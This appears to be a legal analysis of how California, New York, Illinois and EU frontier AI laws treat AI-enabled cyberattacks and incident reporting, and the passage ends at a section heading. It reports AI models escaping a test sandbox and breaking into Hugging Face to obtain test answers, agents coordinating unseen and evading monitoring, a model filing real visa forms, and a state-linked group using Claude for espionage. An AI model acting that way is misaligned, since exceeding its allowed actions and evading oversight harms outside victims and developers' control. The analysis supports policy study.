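# AI-enabled cyberattacks as catastrophic risk under California, New York, Illinois and EU law

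## The laws, the companies they bind and the duties they impose

Frontier AI laws govern the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such rules since 2024, and all four require developers to assess the risk of a large cyberattack, among other harms. This section describes what these laws would require, and of whom, if an AI system carried out a major cyberattack or helped people carry one out.

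Most of the duties apply before an attack. The laws require developers to write down how they will detect and limit dangerous capabilities, and to disclose much of this. The state laws also require developers to follow what they have published. Developers must report certain incidents after they occur. Ordinary criminal law still covers the attacker, and the AI laws give victims no right to sue the developer.

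### The four laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the state as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

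Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the act imposed broad obligations without enough detail and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They rewrote the act on California's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

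Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, starting with whistleblower protections and a duty to file identifying details with the state. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act is a much broader statute, but its duties for providers of general-purpose models are the part relevant to cyberattacks of this kind. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's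 term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states all this in general terms, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. The Code names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that a signatory with such a model must always assess. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show compliance. The Act also binds providers that don't sign, and they must satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers cyber offence. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and none of the large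 Chinese developers was on the list.

That same month OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat any company that had signed the Code as compliant with the state's requirements. But SB 53 lets a developer substitute only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

### Which companies the laws cover

The state laws apply to whoever trains the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

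All three states use these two thresholds. The December 2025 version of New York's act also required more than $100 million in computing costs, but the March amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm alert by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), still lists the old test. New York's act also differs from California's SB 53 in scope. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. SB 53 contains neither limit, so it may reach developers based outside California.

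The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure. Its duties for such models have no revenue threshold, so a mid-sized company can be subject to all of them for a model that none of the three state laws covers.

Companies that only use, license or host someone else's model, or build products on it, are not frontier developers, as DWT points out. If a logistics company rents an AI agent from a developer and the agent breaks into a bank, neither the logistics company nor the bank has any duties under the state laws. Any duties that arise fall on the developer. If the agent runs on a model that took less than 10^26 operations to train, there may be no covered developer. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant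 catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

### Duties before any attack

The central duty in the state laws is for a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, review it every year and comply with it. The framework explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage). SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The important ones for cyberattacks are the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

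SB 53 does not specify where the thresholds should lie or how strong the safeguards should be. A developer may legally set a high threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and it may later loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must follow the framework it has published.

Any frontier developer, large or small, also has a second duty, which is to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when this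 is mainly for evaluation. A model kept inside the company needs no transparency report, regardless of its capabilities.

For such models, California and New York rely on separate, confidential reports. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another schedule. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. California exempts the summaries from its public records law.

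The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they bar large developers from misstating how well they follow their own frameworks. SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but New York's act does not. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming the company and its contacts, and to share the cost of running the scheme.

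A signatory of the EU Code takes on similar duties. It writes a safety and security framework with its own risk tiers and prepares a report on each model before placing it on the market. The main difference is that the full documents go to the AI Office and the public sees summaries at most, whereas the American laws generally require publication but allow redactions for trade secrets and security.

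### Penalties and audits

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU, AI Act | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

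The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. In the EU, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, or 3%. According to Morrison Foerster, the first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before amendments cut both by 90%. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than $1 million. Its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

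Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls. The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and explain each departure from the law. Levi and colleagues write that within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. California and New York depend more on regulators, employees and outsiders to notice when a company has departed from its framework.

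### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such a claim within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

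OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had taken the same position in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. In response to that admission, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

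The dispute is over the meaning of a framework that OpenAI wrote itself. Such disputes are bound to arise under SB 53, because it makes each company's own framework binding. OpenAI's account of what it intended is plausible, but the timing weakens it, because the company could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons. Good faith may not protect OpenAI either, since SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements and does not extend to the separate penalty for failing to follow a framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would mainly affect the size of the penalty, which depends on severity.

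No court has had the chance to rule on this. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different event, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that were being tested. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these laws for their remedies. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up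 profits, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties of up to $1 million.

### The federal effort to override state AI laws

A Trump administration executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they see as an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

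Congress could override the state acts by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the suspension would cover laws on AI development, which all three state acts regulate. In mid-November a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois acts are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

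## When a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk

The main duties in the state laws depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that criminals direct with help from AI generally falls outside the definition, even if it does the same damage. The EU's Code of Practice covers both kinds of attack.

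### The state definition

Section 22757.11(c) of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. The harm is serious enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses together exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

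- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this wording. DWT calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

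The definition covers risks, so developers must consider an attack before it causes harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but SB 53 defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. It is therefore unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would cause $50 billion in damage is material.

The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it does not have to be the only cause. If an AI agent finds a software flaw and breaks in through it, the model has contributed materially even if ordinary malware then destroys the data. A model that only translated a ransom note probably has not contributed materially. SB 53 also expressly excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

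The words "single incident" limit how far losses can be added together. Suppose an agent attacks 40 companies separately over six months and costs each of them $75 million. The total is $3 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have treated this case differently because it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025). The legislature dropped the last two terms, which suggests that losses from a campaign of separate attacks can no longer be combined. A single piece of malware that spreads to 40 companies in one night could still reasonably count as a single incident.

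The definition lists theft and extortion separately from cyberattacks, so it can cover an agent that takes money without hacking anything, for example by deceiving a bank's staff. The theft or extortion must also occur without meaningful human oversight. That condition doesn't apply when a model escapes its developer's or user's control and causes harm on the same scale, which the definition covers whether or not the model commits a cyberattack.

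SB 53 also excludes two other things from catastrophic risk. The first is information a model provides, if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This exclusion matters less for cyberattacks than for weapons, because the cyberattack clause concerns what a model does. An agent that breaks into a power company using a published technique has done more than provide information. The second is lawful federal government activity, which would include a lawful American military cyber operation but not a foreign one.

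### Why attacks directed by people fall outside

The cyberattack clause applies only when the model itself engages in the conduct without meaningful human oversight. Unlike the weapons clause, which covers a model that helps a person build a weapon, it does not cover a model that helps a person hack. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* likewise summarizes the clause as covering an "autonomous cyberattack", and DWT writes of an "unsupervised" one.

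The bill's history supports this reading. The July 2025 draft that Bennett analyzed listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, with no condition about human oversight. By September, the word "assist" was gone and the oversight condition applied to cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists narrower definitions among the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to meet opponents' concerns. But another change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to more than 50 in the final version.

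Two parts of SB 53 could support a broader reading. In the findings, the California Legislature mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of the catastrophic risks that could come from malicious use or malfunction. It also instructs courts to interpret the act liberally. But a court would find it hard to use general findings to restore a word that the legislature removed from the definition.

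California's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered some AI assistance. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model either conducted the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them. The bill counted a series of attacks together and did not restrict the damage to property. For crimes outside critical infrastructure, it required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight, which is easier to meet than SB 53's condition of "no meaningful" oversight. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity.

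SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53, which California enacted, mostly requires developers to assess and disclose their risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

### How the EU defines the risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and impact, with no threshold for deaths or financial damage. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.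 That impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses and users that build on or rely on a model).

The Code of Practice turns this into named risks. Its Safety and Security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It gives two examples of how a model could create such a risk:

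- by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors";
- by significantly increasing the impact that an attacker can achieve, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws.

Both examples describe making human attackers more capable, which SB 53's cyberattack clause does not cover. Under the Code, autonomy matters only as something that can increase the risk. The chapter lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with a model's access to tools and the number of its users. Loss of control, which covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, is treated as a separate risk.

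The EU's approach is broader but less precise. The Code does not specify how large a "large-scale" attack must be or how much help is "significant", so two providers could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Three test cases

The first case is a real one from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.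 Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

The other two cases are hypothetical and differ only in who directs the attack. In the ransomware case, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find a flaw in software that many ports and freight companies rely on. The model writes the malware and a step-by-step plan for releasing it. The gang chooses the victims, launches the attack in a single night and negotiates the ransoms. Nobody is hurt, but the victims lose $3 billion in destroyed data, ruined equipment and ransom payments.

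In the unsupervised-agent case, a company leaves an AI agent running on an unrelated task. With no one watching, the agent finds the same flaw, attacks the same ports and freight companies, and demands ransoms. The losses are again $3 billion.

| Case | State laws | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU Code: cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | No. People directed it, and Anthropic reported no harm on the required scale | No. Anthropic reported no harm on the required scale | Probably yes |
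| $3 billion ransomware attack by a gang | No. People directed it | Yes. The model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
| $3 billion attack by an unsupervised agent | Yes | Yes. The model itself attacked critical infrastructure | Yes, and probably loss of control too |

The ransomware attack falls outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk because humans oversaw it, even though the damage is three times the threshold and the model's help was essential. It would still fall outside if the gang's AI agents did 90% of the work, as long as the gang meaningfully supervised them.

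In practice the gap may be smaller than it looks in the table. A developer has to assess whether its model could carry out a catastrophic attack unsupervised, and a model with that ability could also be very useful to a criminal gang. Tests for the autonomous risk will therefore also reveal some of the human-directed risk. They are less likely to flag a model that cannot complete an attack alone but helps a skilled team work much faster.

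### How much oversight is "meaningful"?

Many attacks will fall between the two invented examples. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into a group of ports and extort their owners, then leaves it alone for four days. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether this one instruction takes the attack outside the definition.

The better reading is that an initial instruction does not count as oversight, intervention or supervision. People ordinarily do these things while work is under way, and here nobody did any of them after the start. The structure of the definition also supports this reading. People start almost every AI agent with some instruction, so if that were enough, the cyberattack clause would apply to little except agents that departed from their instructions, and the control clause already covers many of those.

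The opposing argument is that choosing the target is the most important decision in an attack, and that the clause applies only if there is no meaningful human involvement of the listed kinds. This argument is stronger when the instructions are more detailed. A criminal who specifies the victims, the methods and when to stop has controlled much of what the agent does, even if he never checks on it again.

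The espionage campaign is closer to the line than the table implies. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic describes the campaign as having "minimal human oversight". Even so, the operators had real power over the attack because they could stop it at each major stage. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) also concludes that humans directed and oversaw the espionage campaign, in contrast to the AI-run break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

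As models become more reliable, attackers will have less need to check the models' work. A gang that approves every request without reading it would have only nominal oversight, so its attacks could fall within the definition. The clause makes no exception for malicious supervision, so the same damage would, rather oddly, fall outside the definition if the gang watched its agents carefully. The developer may also struggle to tell these cases apart, because its records show what users typed but not how closely they were watching.

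New York may be able to settle some of these questions first. According to DWT, its Department of Financial Services can issue rules as needed to implement the RAISE Act, while California's law doesn't give its administering agency such broad power.

### Which losses count toward $1 billion

Past cyberattacks have caused losses above $1 billion, though none of these examples involved a frontier model. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their data unrecoverable. *Wired* reported in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose $200 million to $300 million.

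NotPetya would probably meet SB 53's damage threshold. Its makers released one piece of malware, so there is a good case that the damage came from a single incident, and SB 53's definition doesn't limit the count to losses in California. Property damage would only need to make up a little over a tenth of the $10 billion.

A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is harder to classify. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of major cyber events, put the damage at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Much of this came from halted production at the carmaker and its suppliers. If lost business counts as loss of property, the attack is well above the threshold. Otherwise, other losses, such as damaged systems and data, would have to make up about 40% of the total to reach the threshold, which seems unlikely.

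SB 53 does not settle whether income lost because of a cyberattack counts as property damage. It defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data and stolen money should count. But a factory that cannot operate for a month loses income it expected to earn, and lawyers often treat such income separately from property. In summarizing the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) refers to "economic damages", which would naturally include lost business, while the Center for AI Safety refers to "property damages".

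The exclusion for equity gives some support to the broader reading. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to or loss of property, and the legislature would hardly have needed to say so if it thought that only destroyed or stolen things could count. But shares are themselves intangible property, so the legislature may only have wanted to keep a fall in the stock market from making a modest attack count as a catastrophe. The earlier draft's phrase, damage to "rights in money or property", might have covered lost income more easily, and the removal of that phrase slightly favors the narrower reading.

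The safest course for a developer assessing risk in advance is to count lost business, which is often a large part of the cost of a cyberattack. A developer that leaves it out could conclude that a very damaging attack is below the threshold.

### Is the threshold too high and too narrow?

One argument for the present definition is that the same model can find software flaws for criminals and for the people who need to repair them. Anthropic cites this dual use when explaining why it continues to release such models. If any assistance with a cyberattack counted, almost every good coding model might pose a catastrophic risk, and developers might respond by restricting tools that defenders need. Another argument is that criminal law already covers human attackers, whereas when an AI agent acts alone, there may be no one who intended the crime.

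Limited evidence is another reason to restrict the definition to extreme harm, since a mistaken rule would then do less damage. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Bennett quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary.

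The same report warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This is a particular problem for SB 53 because one of its purposes is to collect evidence, and a high threshold excludes many smaller events that regulators could learn from. Covino and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below the states' reporting thresholds, so incidents of this severity "can go entirely unreported".

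Critics can also point to the weapons clause. If expert help with a biological weapon counts when a person directs the work, then expert help with a cyberattack that kills as many people arguably should too. A biological weapon might kill far more people than most cyberattacks could, but the definition already accounts for that difference by requiring the same minimum harm from both.

The arguments for a narrow law therefore support the $1 billion threshold better than they support the oversight condition. A high threshold already excludes ordinary hacking and minor assistance. The legislature could cover expert-level help with cyberattacks on that scale and still exempt routine coding advice by keeping the exclusion for publicly available information. This would add only modest work for many developers, since those that follow the EU Code must already assess how much their models help human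 attackers.

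## Which cyberattacks must be reported under the state laws

The state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and few cyberattacks qualify. The term covers four kinds of event, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without being instructed to, and California officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI and Governor Newsom, among others, have since proposed changes to the law, but the definition had not changed by 6 December 2026.

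### The four kinds of incident

A developer may discover a catastrophic risk without having an incident to report. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such a finding belongs in the developer's risk assessments, but it is not an incident because the model has not yet done anything.

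A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

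All three states define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

One injured person is enough for the categories on stolen weights and loss of control, but financial damage doesn't count toward either. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's equipment. The developer must report it if one patient is hurt, but probably doesn't have to if nobody is hurt and the hospital group loses $900 million, because that loss is also too small for a catastrophic risk. The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm.

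### Deadlines and what a report contains

In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours, and in California this report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty applies to any frontier developer (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), although SB 53's penalties apply only to large ones.

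The report can be very short. SB 53 requires it to include the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain how its safeguards failed or what it will change. Arnold and Llerena list other details that officials would want after a break-in, including how the company detected it, how soon it told the victims, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

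The public does not see these reports, because California exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Legislature also told the office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so a victim can alert the state even if the developer does not.

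From 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only what the law requires, the first edition may contain very little about the break-ins of 2026.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

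Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model built for internal research. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services.

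OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. By September it had concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developer did not intend) to solve hard tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that Anthropic's AI agents had gained access to outside organizations' systems during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and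 submitted it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

The public learned of the summer's incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, so it is hard to know how many other incidents companies have not disclosed. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, made the same point in July, noting that other developers' silence did not mean that nothing had happened.

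### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Only California's law could have applied to the break-in, since the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The state's position was that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had informed law enforcement and other government authorities about it.

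Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were a little less certain. They found that three of the four categories did not apply, because each requires a kind of actual harm that the break-in did not cause. No one was injured, and the financial damage was limited. They found each element of the fourth category, deception, open to argument.

It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They got around its controls, but that is different from misleading the people who built those controls. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later, in August, OpenAI staff said the agents had coordinated with one another through message boards, and Newsom has since referred to agents at AI companies that went undetected for months in some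 instances. But poor monitoring could explain this as well as deception could.

The exception for tests is also in dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, and their reading is better. The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and had tried to keep the agents from reaching real companies.

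In April, during an earlier test at Anthropic, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic to do this, the company could have argued that the test was designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI, by contrast, did not give its agents such a challenge. The exception also applies only to the deception category, so a developer would still have to report a test in which loss of control injured someone.

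The last element is whether the break-in showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Their reasoning may give too much weight to the damage. The deception category concerns what an incident reveals about future risk, and this one showed that agents could leave a test environment and attack a real company with no one directing them. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it implied that its models' theoretical hacking abilities applied in real-world settings. A developer could reply that its assessments had already accounted for those abilities, so the break-in did not increase the risk.

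The lack of clear evidence of deception is probably the best reason to accept the state's position. It is a strange reason not to require a report of an attack on an outside company, since deception made little difference to what happened to Hugging Face. The lack of a reporting duty may help explain why Attorney General Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois in 2027, because they use the same definition.

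### The two invented $3 billion attacks

The unsupervised agent that attacks ports and freight companies causes harm from a catastrophic risk, so its developer must report the attack. The duty depends on the developer discovering what happened, which could take time. The company that left the agent running doesn't have to tell anyone, and the victims may not know which model attacked them, just as Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it.

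If a criminal gang directs the same attack with a frontier model's help, the developer has no duty to report it. The attack is not a catastrophic risk under the state definition because people supervised it. The gang may have lied to get the model's help, but the deception category covers only deception by the model. If the attack closed a hospital and a patient died, the death would make the attack reportable only if the developer had lost control of the model or the gang had gained unauthorized access to its weights.

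| Kind of incident | Hugging Face break-in | $3 billion attack by a gang | $3 billion attack by an unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, with injury | No | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The damage was too small | No. People directed it | Yes |
| Loss of control, with injury | No. Nobody was hurt | No | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | Doubtful | No | Not on these facts |
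| **Must the developer report it?** | Probably not | No | Yes |

Oddly, a developer must report an attack that hurts one patient if a gang carried it out with stolen model weights, but doesn't have to report one that does $3 billion in damage if the gang paid for ordinary access to the same model.

The laws also leave out attacks that use less powerful models. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other general-purpose models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) treats this kind of gap as urgent, citing a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

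### How the reporting duty became narrower

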